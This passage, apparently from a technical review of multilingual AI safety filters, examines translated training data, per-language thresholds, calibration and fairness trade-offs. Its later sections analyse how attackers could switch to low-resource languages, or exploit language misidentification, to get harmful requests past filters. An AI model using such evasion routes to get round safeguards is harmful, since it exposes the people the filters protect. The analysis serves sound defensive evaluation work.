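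Checks that a translation has kept its meaning are weakest in languages with the least data, because the checking model learned the language from the same small supply of text as the translation model. It has to process Amharic well enough to detect a subtle change of intent. Counting repeated words doesn't require this, so that check still works in Amharic, but it can't catch a fluent translation that is no longer harmful. Human reviewers could, but reviewing hundreds of thousands of examples would be expensive. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because they lacked models good enough to extend their method to them.

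HaloGuard's developers did not check whether translations of harmless requests kept their meaning, reasoning that a softened harmless request is still harmless. But these translations can go wrong in other ways. If the translation of a question about the history of explosives drops the word "explosives", the filter learns little from it. If a translator turns a harmless English idiom into a literal threat, the filter learns to treat a threat as safe.

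Translation quality may contribute to HaloGuard's high false positive rates in its Indic and Southeast Asian groups, but the choice of translator can't fully explain them. One model translated both the Indic data and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, yet the false positive rate was at least three times as high in the Indic group. Another model translated both the Southeast Asian and European data, and the rate was at least three times as high in the Southeast Asian group.

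### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Developers could avoid translating training data into low-resource languages if training on related languages were enough. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tested this with XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages. They translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages, used XLM-R to turn each prompt into a vector, and averaged the vectors for each language. They then grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. One cluster contains Hindi, Tamil, Sinhala and other South Asian languages, and another contains Swahili, Hausa and Amharic.

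They chose one or two languages from each group for safety training, 13 in all, including English, Chinese, Hindi, Tamil, Arabic and Swahili. The training data consisted of about 30,000 English examples and their translations into the other 12 languages. The larger of the two resulting filters, CREST-Large, has 560 million parameters.

Training on a language from the same regional group as the test languages helped, though not always by much. On six South Asian languages, a version trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.3, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version was ahead by less than a point. For Assamese, training on Assamese itself scored 84.7 and training on Hindi scored 83.9. For Sindhi, training on Hindi did slightly better than training on Sindhi.

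Bansal and Mishra tested CREST-Large on 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training. Its F1 averaged 84.8 in these languages and 86.3 in English. This gap is misleadingly small because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100 on them.

The scores on those sets still reveal the miss rate. When every text is harmful, precision is always 100%, so with F1 written as a fraction:

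Miss rate = (2 − 2 × F1) ÷ (2 − F1)

The table shows the average result of this formula across the harmful-only sets. The other columns give F1 on the two sets that also contain harmless prompts, Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors.

| Language | Average miss rate, harmful-only sets | F1, Aegis 2.0 | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.0% | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Galician | 19.8% | 83.7 | 77.9 |
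| Javanese | 17.5% | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 18.1% | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 20.8% | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 24.5% | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Average of all 11 unseen languages | 20.5% | 81.3 | 73.7 |

CREST-Large missed about as much harmful text in the unseen languages as in English, but its F1 fell by about four points on the sets that included harmless text, which suggests that it blocks more harmless text in those languages. In Thai, it missed less harmful text than in English on the harmful-only sets, yet had its lowest F1 on JBB-Behaviors. Half the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmless, so a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of 66.7, only two points below the Thai result.

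Bansal and Mishra do not report false positive rates, but CREST-Large's F1 of 69.8 on XSTest implies a high one. If it caught between 80% and 100% of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, it must have blocked between 39% and 69% of the 250 harmless ones. XSTest is in English, so the false positives are not limited to unseen languages.

The non-English test sets, like the training data, were machine translations. CREST-Large had an F1 of 56.8 on a set of untranslated questions about culture-specific harms. Because all of those questions are harmful, that score means it missed about 60% of them. Transfer between related languages evidently did not help it detect local kinds of harm.

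### Translated data in Anthropic's filters

HaloGuard's developers modelled their method on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model generates harmful and harmless examples from written rules about what the filter should allow and block. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary both kinds of example, which should help prevent the bias against whole scripts that appeared in an early version of HaloGuard.

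Using more kinds of variation generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. The experiment did not measure the effect of translation separately from the other changes. The filters blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the chat model alone blocked 14%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs.

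A newer version uses a probe that reads the chat model's activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. It used about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that checked everything.

Neither paper breaks down its headline results by language, so the overall rate could be 0.05% even with severe overblocking in a language with little traffic. If a language made up 0.1% of traffic and the filter flagged a fifth of its messages, those flags would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. Miss rates could also vary by language. The classifier checks only conversations that the probe sends on, so it can't correct the probe's misses in a language that the chat model represents poorly.

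### Errors, cost and mixed text compared

The table compares the published results. They come from different tests, so the figures do not rank the filters.

| Filter | Harmful text missed | False positive rate | Cost and delay | Mixed-language text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | No separate figure; 29.6% of all verdicts wrong across 132 languages | Not in the main results | Translates and writes reasoning before each verdict | 83% accurate on 100 prompts |
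| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 54% of Thai tweets, 35% of Ukrainian texts | Not reported | No translation step; 7 billion parameters | Missed about 17% of harmful prompts |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 1.9% on average | 23.9% on average | No translation step; 0.8 billion parameters | Not reported; no mixed text in the translated data |
| CREST-Large | About 20% in 11 unseen languages | Not reported | More than ten times as fast as large filters | Missed about 14% of harmful prompts |
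| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Not reported by language | Not reported; flagged 0.05% of all traffic | Mostly reuses the chat model's activations | Not reported |

HaloGuard's results in Chinese, Japanese and Korean are the best evidence that a fix can lower both false positive and evasion rates. Before the developers added translated training data, the filter missed far more translated harmful prompts than English ones. The smaller released filter was trained on both harmful and harmless translations. It missed only 1.4% of harmful prompts in this language group and, unlike the early build, blocked harmless prompts about as often as in English. The same method left very high false positive rates in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, so training on both kinds of translation is not always enough.

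Training on more languages is usually cheaper in the long run than translating first, because the developer pays for translation once instead of for every request. Training the smaller HaloGuard took eight hours on two Nvidia H100 chips once the data was ready. But translating first lets an operator improve the translation model or update the English classifier without preparing new safety data in every language.

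Mixed-language text remains a weak point for every approach. The miss rates for PolyGuard and CREST in the table come from a collection of harmful mixed-language prompts, on which Llama Guard 3 missed about 38%. The collection has no harmless prompts, so CREST may do well partly by blocking mixed text in general. X-Guard's 100 prompts, half of them harmless, each combine whole questions in different languages, which are easier to separate than languages mixed within a sentence. Llama Guard 3 was 62% accurate on them.

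HaloGuard's developers told translators to write Hindi only in Devanagari, never in Latin letters, and they acknowledge that the filter only partly covers Hinglish. BanglaShield's results suggest that developers should add romanized and mixed examples to the training data, since training on one written form carried over poorly to another. Translating text before filtering it would not avoid the problem, because a translator can misread romanized text, as chat models did with romanized Arabic.

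An operator could also combine the two approaches. Blocking whatever either filter flags would reduce misses but add false positives. Averaging the filters' scores may work better. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that averaging their scores caught more attacks while flagging the same share of ordinary conversations. A translating filter and a multilingual one should also make different mistakes, since one depends on the translation and the other on its training in that language. None of the five projects tested this combination.

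## Setting a separate threshold for each language

To set a threshold for one language, an operator collects labelled text in that language, chooses a target error rate and finds the score that produces it. The filter itself doesn't change. For a false positive rate of 2%, the operator runs the filter on, say, 1,000 harmless Hindi texts and sets the threshold at the score that only 20 of them exceed. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, write this rule as a quantile:

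Threshold for language *L* = the score that a share 1 − α of harmless texts in *L* do not exceed

Here α is the target false positive rate. To hold the miss rate at, for example, 5% instead, the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of harmful texts score below it.

Setting a threshold to meet a target false positive rate requires only harmless text, which ordinary traffic supplies in large amounts, but setting it to meet a target miss rate requires harmful text in the language. Outside English, that text is often translated and has the flaws that translation introduces.

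### A shift in scores and a loss of separation

An invented example shows what a new threshold can and can't repair. The scores are the sums that a filter computes before converting them to probabilities, so they can exceed 1. In each language, the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. For a threshold *t*:

False positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − harmless mean)

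Miss rate = Φ(*t* − harmful mean)

As before, Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Language | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Y | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| Y | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| X | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| X | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
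| X | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

In language Y, all scores are one point higher than in English, so raising the threshold by one point restores the English error rates exactly. In language X, the mean scores of harmful and harmless texts are only 2 points apart, compared with 3.5 in English, so no threshold can match both English error rates. A threshold of 3 matches the English false positive rate but misses half of all harmful texts. A threshold of 1.5 matches the English miss rate but blocks almost a third of harmless texts.

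At the shared threshold of 2, both languages have a false positive rate of 15.9%. An operator who measured only false positives would not know that one language needs a new threshold and the other needs a better filter.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how new thresholds would change real filters' error rates. The table below applies it to error rates from *HaloGuard 1.0* and Kabir and colleagues' test on Bangla, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Each new threshold makes the false positive rate match the filter's rate in English (for HaloGuard) or in Bangla script (for the others).

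| Filter and text | False positive rate, measured | Miss rate, measured | False positive rate, new threshold | Miss rate, new threshold (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 0.8B, Indic group | 68.5% | 5.8% | 22.1% | 37% |
| HaloGuard 0.8B, Southeast Asian group | 62.7% | 8.7% | 22.1% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, romanized Bangla | 19.8% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 94% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, romanized Bangla | 5.6% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 75% |
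| IndicGuard, romanized Bangla | 4.7% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 46% |

The first four rows resemble language X. HaloGuard could block harmless Indic text as rarely as it blocks harmless English text, but it would then miss more than a third of harmful Indic text, compared with 0.3% of harmful English text. IndicGuard partly resembles language Y, but even with a lower threshold it would miss more harmful romanized text than harmful text in Bangla script.

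### Separate thresholds on other classifiers

Most direct tests of separate thresholds involve classifiers other than safety filters. Nemecek and colleagues studied detectors for watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that let software recognize AI-generated text. They compared a single threshold shared by 11 languages with a separate threshold for each language, both set for a 1% false positive rate.

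The gain depended on how well the scores separated watermarked from unwatermarked text. For one combination of watermark and language model, with an average AUC of 0.978, replacing the shared threshold with separate ones raised detection of watermarked text from 21.5% to 79.4%. For another, with an average AUC of 0.621, detection rose only from 22.5% to 23.7%.

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a classifier that sorts news articles by topic in 16 languages. It labels an article only if exactly one topic meets a probability threshold, and otherwise passes the article to a person. With a threshold shared across languages, 79.5% of its automatic labels for Somali articles were correct. A threshold set on Somali text raised this to 94.4%, but the share of Somali articles that went to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. A safety filter that separated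 harmful from harmless text poorly in a language, and had no human reviewers for uncertain cases, would wrongly block harmless text or miss harmful text.

Differences between languages also remained in a larger test. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial services 1,000 short user requests in 51 languages, and the services had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options. A request went to a person if the best option had a probability below 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 27% of Javanese ones.

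The researchers then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for errors in 5% of automatic decisions. The services still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language. Translating the requests into English first reduced that gap to between 7 and 14 points, although for gpt-6-luna the change was within the margin of error.

### Calibrating the scores of guard models

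In the narrower statistical sense, a filter is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models. They grouped verdicts by the model's confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the differences. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points for requests and 11.4 for answers.

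Most of the errors came from overconfidence. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) later found overconfidence in other filters, particularly Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but give unreliable probabilities.

Overconfidence makes thresholds harder to set because it crowds many different scores together near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. An operator therefore needs the unrounded score, but some guard models, like the Taiwanese filter in *TWGuard* (2026), return only a word by default. The version of gpt-6-luna that Yao and colleagues tested rounded its probabilities to two decimals, which rules out any threshold between 0.99 and 1.

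Two common methods rescale scores after training. If *z* is the sum behind a score and σ is the logistic function, then:

Temperature scaling: new score = σ(*z* ÷ *T*)

Platt scaling: new score = σ(*a* × *z* + *b*)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling changes only the scale, while Platt scaling also adds a shift. The shift matters for languages like Y. Suppose a harmless text has a sum *z* of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 lowers the score to 0.73, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks the text. Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = −3 lowers the score to 0.27, so the text passes. Platt scaling with a threshold of 0.5 is the same as moving the threshold on *z* to −*b*/*a*, so it too leaves separation unchanged.

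In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on seven English safety test sets. Temperature scaling, with one temperature fitted per model, cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size but changed no verdicts, so error rates stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts both before and after the correction.

These studies calibrate each model as a whole rather than separately for each language. *IndicGuard* (2026) claims a threshold calibrated across languages, but its evidence is that F1 is similar for requests and answers. That similarity doesn't show that either error rate is stable.

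No deployed safety filter is publicly known to use a separate threshold for each language, although a company could do so without disclosing it. Available descriptions suggest that shared thresholds are normal. Oblakov and colleagues' filter uses a threshold of 0.5 for both Russian and English, and Nemecek and colleagues treat a shared threshold as usual for watermark detectors.

### Equal error rates in every language

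An operator who sets separate thresholds must decide what should be equal across languages. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a standard called equalized odds. A classifier meets it if its false positive rate and its miss rate are each the same for every group.

Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and plotting all the pairs for a language produces its ROC curve. Separate thresholds can equalize both rates only where the languages' curves meet. English and language Y have the same curve, so every pair available in English is also available in Y. The curves for English and X meet only at the two ends, where the filter blocks everything or nothing.

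The operator could still equalize both rates by making the filter worse in English. Hardt and colleagues do this by choosing at random between two thresholds. If the filter used a threshold of 0.48 for a random half of English texts and 3.02 for the other half, both of its English error rates would be about 16%, the same as in X at a threshold of 2. English users would face seven times as many wrong blocks, more harmful English text would pass, and speakers of X would gain nothing directly.

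Hardt and colleagues argue that the standard gives companies a reason to improve their classifiers. When the worst-served group limits performance for everyone, poor classification hurts the company, which can reduce the damage by collecting better data. The argument is weaker for safety filters, because part of the damage would fall on the victims of harmful content that companies deliberately let through.

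A looser standard equalizes only one of the two error rates, which ordinary thresholds can always do when scores vary continuously. Which rate to equalize depends on whose interests come first. An equal false positive rate is fairest to people whose harmless requests the filter blocks, since a Yoruba speaker with a medical question has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being blocked than an English speaker with the same question. For victims of harm the filter missed, such as someone who loses money to a scam, an equal miss rate is better.

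In language X, the two standards conflict. The threshold of 3 protects harmless users but lets half of the harmful texts through, while 1.5 protects potential victims but blocks 30.9% of harmless texts. Even an equal miss rate doesn't protect potential victims equally if one language has more harmful requests, since three times as many harmful requests means three times as many get through.

### When harmful text is more common in one language

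When languages differ in their share of harmful text, equalizing false positive rates can also conflict with making flags equally reliable. This conflict became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

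Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. If *p* is the share of cases that are truly positive, *V* the share of positive verdicts that are correct, *F* the false positive rate and *M* the miss rate, then:

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

If two groups have the same *V* but different values of *p*, they can't have both the same *F* and the same *M*. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

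The formula applies to filters too. Suppose 1% of English requests and 3% of requests in language Y are harmful, perhaps because attackers have switched to Y. With thresholds of 2 in English and 3 in Y, the two languages have equal error rates, but 29% of blocked requests are harmful in English and 56% in Y. The operator could equalize these percentages by lowering the threshold in Y to 2.45. The false positive rate in Y would then rise to 7.4%, more than three times the English rate, and the miss rate would fall to 2.0%.

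Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same probability of harm in every group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in every group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal shares of harmful cases or the classifier predicts perfectly. An ambiguous request is more likely to be harmful in a language where harmful requests are common, so a calibrated filter must score it higher there. Harmless requests in that language then tend to score higher too. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) adds that when scores must stay calibrated, equalizing one error rate widens the gap in the other.

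For automatic blocking, equal error rates are a better goal than equally reliable blocks. A block's reliability depends on how many other people send harmful requests in the same language, which a harmless user can't control. Equal reliability makes more sense when a reviewer later uses a flag to make a decision about an individual, such as whether to suspend an account, because the reviewer needs a flag to mean the same thing in every language.

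### How many labelled texts a threshold needs

Verifying a low error rate takes many texts. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless texts, its false positive rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the formula given earlier for prompt injections.

Aziz and colleagues calibrated their classifier with 32 harmless texts in each language. With a sample that small, a single error changes the measured false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points, and even zero errors are compatible with a true rate of 8.9%. Such a sample can improve a badly placed threshold, but it can't confirm that the threshold meets a 1% target.

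Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labelled texts per language are enough to set a threshold. Their target was a 10% error rate, and with 200 texts the actual rate typically varied by about 2 percentage points from one sample to another. With a 1% target, the same number of texts would typically give a variation of about 0.7 points, or about 70% of the target.

A threshold fitted to meet an error target exactly on a sample also exceeds that target about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to make the threshold too low as too high. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 500 labelled requests per language, 49% to 53% of the thresholds exceeded the 5% error target on new requests. An operator who wants to meet a target reliably therefore has to fit the threshold to a lower error rate.

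*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method for this, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. From the sample size, it calculates how many harmless texts can score above the threshold while the true false positive rate still stays below the target with high probability. The table shows the method applied to English in the invented example, with a target of 1% and 95% confidence.

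| Harmless texts | Number allowed above the threshold | Typical threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 2.83 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.60 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 2.39 | 13% |
| Unlimited | Exactly 1% | 2.33 | 12% |

With a small sample, the operator has to set a cautious threshold, which lets more harmful text through. With 300 harmless texts, the filter misses about twice as much harmful text as it would if the operator knew the scores exactly. Languages with little labelled text would therefore have higher miss rates even if the filter separated harmful from harmless text equally well in every language.

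Trying many thresholds and keeping the best requires still more data, because one may do well by luck. To confirm an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, Yao and colleagues needed 45 error-free decisions when they tested thresholds in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure. They needed 122 when they corrected for testing 50 thresholds at once. With 300 labelled requests per language, the fixed-order method confirmed a threshold in 63%, 55% and 11% of trials on the three services.

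The choice of texts matters as much as their number. If the harmless sample is mostly small talk, few texts will score high, and the threshold will be too low for news reports or medical questions. In Tuzhykov's test, for example, the only harmless messages blocked were those that closely resembled harmful ones.

### Pooling similar languages

Setting thresholds for 100 languages, with 300 harmless texts per language, requires 30,000 labelled texts, and more if romanized text has its own threshold. Romanized text probably should have its own, because in a filter like Llama Guard 3, a single threshold for Bangla would be wrong for Bengali script, romanized text, or both.

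Operators could reduce the work by pooling languages, but a pooled threshold guarantees only the average false positive rate. If English and language Y share a threshold of 2.72 and have equal numbers of harmless texts, the average is the intended 2.3%, but the rate is 0.3% in English and 4.3% in Y. The filter also misses 21.8% of harmful text in English and 3.8% in Y.

Pooling languages works when their scores are similar, but languages that share a script can still have different scores. Urdu and Farsi both use Arabic-based scripts, but in Khan and colleagues' test the newest Llama Guard flagged many more requests in Urdu than in Farsi. An operator could try the language groups that Bansal and Mishra used to choose training languages, but their study doesn't show whether those groups would work for thresholds.

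Evidence is mixed on how well calibration in one language carries over to others. Aziz and colleagues' classifier for Gemma had an average F1 of 0.91 both in the low-resource language used to calibrate it and in other languages, but for Llama, F1 fell from 0.80 in the calibration language to 0.63 in the others. A small sample from each language can show whether it can share a threshold with other languages. If 5 of 32 harmless texts in a language exceed a shared threshold meant to flag only 1% of such texts, that language needs its own threshold.

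Text in the wrong language can also distort a pool. One watermark detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested caught no watermarked text at the shared threshold of 14.14. Some of the normal text was not in the requested language, and this had raised the threshold. After the researchers removed that text, the threshold fell to 4.53 and the detector caught 98.7% of watermarked text.

Separate thresholds also depend on language identification, which Vangala and Navya note is weaker for low-resource languages. In the invented example, if the software mistakes a harmless text in Y for English, the filter applies the English threshold of 2 and blocks the text 15.9% of the time instead of 2.3%. If the software mistakes a harmful English text for Y, the filter applies the threshold of 3 and passes the text 30.9% of the time instead of 6.7%.

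### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold's measured false positive rate applies only to text similar to the sample used to set it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested filters that judge AI models' replies by their similarity to other text. The researchers set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies, which would normally imply a false positive rate of at most about 1.5%. When they changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source material, the filters flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

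Even a difference between two portions of the same dataset can make a threshold miss its target. When Vangala and Navya calibrated a tweet classifier on one official portion of a dataset and tested it on another, the correct label passed the threshold for 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets, short of the 90% target. When they mixed the two portions and divided them at random, the classifier met the target. An operator should therefore calibrate on recent traffic rather than a public test set.

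A new version of the filter also needs new thresholds. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 score fell by 28 points when it ran with another model's threshold. A filter with separate thresholds for 100 languages must therefore be recalibrated in all of them after each update.

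Between calibrations, the operator can watch for changes in the share of text that the filter blocks in each language, which may mean that a threshold needs adjusting. If scores for harmless text in language Y rose by half a point, the false positive rate at a threshold of 3 would go from 2.3% to 6.7%, raising the block rate. A wave of harmful requests could also raise the block rate, so the operator would still need people who read the language to label a new sample.

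## What separate thresholds offer to attackers

Ordinary users mostly use the languages they know, but attackers can switch languages, so a filter protects against them only as well as it does in its weakest language. Separate thresholds change the miss rate in each language, so they also change how much an attacker gains by switching.

### The highest miss rate

In the invented example, thresholds of 2 in English and 3 in languages X and Y give all three a false positive rate of 2.3%. The filter then misses 6.7% of harmful requests in English and Y but 50% in X. If tries are independent, the average number needed before one passes is:

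Average tries = 1 ÷ miss rate

An attacker who switches from English to X therefore needs about 2 tries instead of 15. The table compares three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Rule | Blocked per 10,000 harmless requests, English | Language Y | Language X | Highest miss rate | Average tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 2 | 228 | 1,587 | 1,587 | 15.9% (X) | 6 |
| Equal false positive rates | 228 | 228 | 228 | 50.0% (X) | 2 |
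| Equal miss rates | 228 | 228 | 3,085 | 6.7% (all three) | 15 |

Giving Y its own threshold prevents 1,359 false positives per 10,000 harmless requests. It gives attackers no advantage over using English, because the miss rate in Y rises only to the English level. Giving X its own threshold prevents just as many false positives but raises the miss rate in X from 15.9% to 50%.

Equal miss rates close that gap, but they require a lower threshold for X, which wrongly blocks more people who write in it. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the lower threshold causes about 660 extra wrong blocks for each extra harmful request it stops. Equal false positive rates avoid those blocks but let more harmful requests through. Some of the people harmed as a result also speak X, since a scam written in X works best on people who can read it.

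An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one language until attackers switch to that language. If 90% of harmful requests are in English and 10% are in X, thresholds set for equal false positive rates give an overall miss rate of 11%. If every attacker then switches to X, the overall rate rises to 50% with the same filter and thresholds.

The assumption of independent tries makes attacks look easier than they are. A filter gives identical text the same score every time, and a reworded request will often score about the same as the original. But real filters can have wider gaps between languages than the example does. At equal false positive rates, the smaller HaloGuard has an estimated miss rate of 37% in its Indic group and 0.3% in English. If tries were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 3 in the Indic group and more than 300 in English.

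Sampling error adds to the attacker's advantage. Suppose a filter separated harmful from harmless text equally well in 100 languages, and the operator set each threshold from 300 harmless texts. Some thresholds would be too high by chance, and the highest would typically be about 2.4 instead of 2, with a miss rate of about 14% instead of 6.7%. An error that large would be rare in any one language, but the operator should expect it in at least one of the 100.

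### Whether switching languages is worthwhile

Research on strategic classification studies people who change a classifier's input to get a better result. In the model in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), people misreport facts about themselves only if they gain at least as much as they lose by doing so. An attacker who switches from English to X gains a 43-point higher chance of passing the filter when false positive rates are equal, a 9-point higher chance when the threshold is shared, and nothing when miss rates are equal.

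*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) studies classifiers that minimize the highest error rate of any group when people adapt to the classifier. Its model allows adapting to be harder for some groups than for others, which fits language choice, since a bilingual attacker can switch languages more easily than someone who depends on translation software. Minimizing the highest miss rate can't be a safety filter's only goal, because a filter that blocked everything would achieve it.

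Many attackers don't know a language in which the filter is weak, but translation software makes it easy to switch. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) had a language model translate 58 instructions for an AI agent into Swahili and Amharic. A check based on translating the results back into English found that only 4 of the 116 translations needed repairs. However, the instructions concerned tasks such as banking and travel, and a model might refuse to translate openly harmful requests.

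Machine-translated requests may also be easier for a filter to classify than requests people write. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each possible answer. The models were more accurate on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions in all 23 combinations of test and language compared. In one reading test, average accuracy was 97.7% on machine translations and 94.1% on human ones. A filter test made of machine translations may therefore predict misses on attackers' machine-translated requests better than it predicts errors on ordinary users' messages.

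A stronger objection is that an answer in a weak language may be of little use. An attacker needs a request to pass the filter and the chat model to give a usable answer:

Chance of success = miss rate × share of passed requests that get a usable answer

If separate thresholds equalize the false positive rates, an attacker does better in X than in English as long as answers in X are usable more than 13% as often as English ones (6.7 ÷ 50). With a shared threshold of 2, they must be usable more than 42% as often (6.7 ÷ 15.9). Separate thresholds can therefore make a language attractive to attackers even if the chat model handles it badly.

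Whether real languages fall below the break-even point depends on the chat model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that poor comprehension often limited answers in its Yoruba tests, but the newest models understand Yoruba much better. In Bin Safi's tests, rewriting requests did not increase usable harm. Kabir and colleagues found that between 5% and 22% of chat models' answers to harmful and severe Bangla requests gave material or direct help.

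Some chat models can call tools as well as write answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, ten models called a tool for an average of 31.7% of one category of harmful requests in English, 66.7% in Swahili and 79.4% in Lao. The category had only 18 requests, and a tool call does not always lead to harm. Still, when the models didn't call a tool, only 2.0% of their responses to harmful requests were harmful, so it matters whether they call one.

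### Text assigned to the wrong language

An attacker can also benefit from errors in language identification. Harmful English text misidentified as X is judged by X's looser threshold and passes 30.9% of the time instead of 6.7%, even though the filter is strong in English.

GlotLID, a widely used language identification tool from 2023, covered 1,665 languages. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) notes that GlotLID beat competing tools by more than 12 points of F1 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The language of such clean, formal text is easier to identify than that of chat messages. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found in *DIVERS-Bench* that GlotLID's F1 was 93.3 on professional translations but 71.8 on tweets.

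Results on ordinary web pages are similar. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight tools on text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. GlotLID scored 68.6 over the languages it covers, and an older tool that covers fewer languages had the best score, 79.3. These averages give every language equal weight, so they don't mean that a third of all web text is mislabelled. General-purpose language models were no better. On a mixture of test sets, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5 in 76 widely supported languages. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6.

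Short messages give the software little evidence. A simple classifier in *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) correctly identified which of six languages a text was in for 84% of texts under 50 characters and all texts over 150. Its accuracy on short English texts was 82.5%. If a filter applied X's threshold, the loosest, to the other 17.5%, its miss rate for short English texts would rise from 6.7% to 10.9%. That is an upper limit for this example, since some mislabelled texts would get a stricter threshold.

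Language identifiers can also mislabel informal English as another language. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) reports that GlotLID labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. On average, GlotLID gave the correct language a probability of 0.98 for a full sentence but 0.31 for a single word.

Romanized text is harder to identify by language because it lacks the clues that a native script provides. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, trained a classifier that identified romanized text in 20 South Asian languages with 92.2% accuracy, compared with nearly 99% for earlier systems on native scripts. Hindi and Urdu were the hardest to tell apart. A version trained only on machine-romanized text recognized 85.7% of Hindi sentences and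 64.6% of Urdu ones. This confusion would be harmless if a filter scored the two languages alike, so languages that software often confuses are good candidates for a shared threshold. English was not among the 20 languages, so the test doesn't show how often software mistakes romanized text for English.

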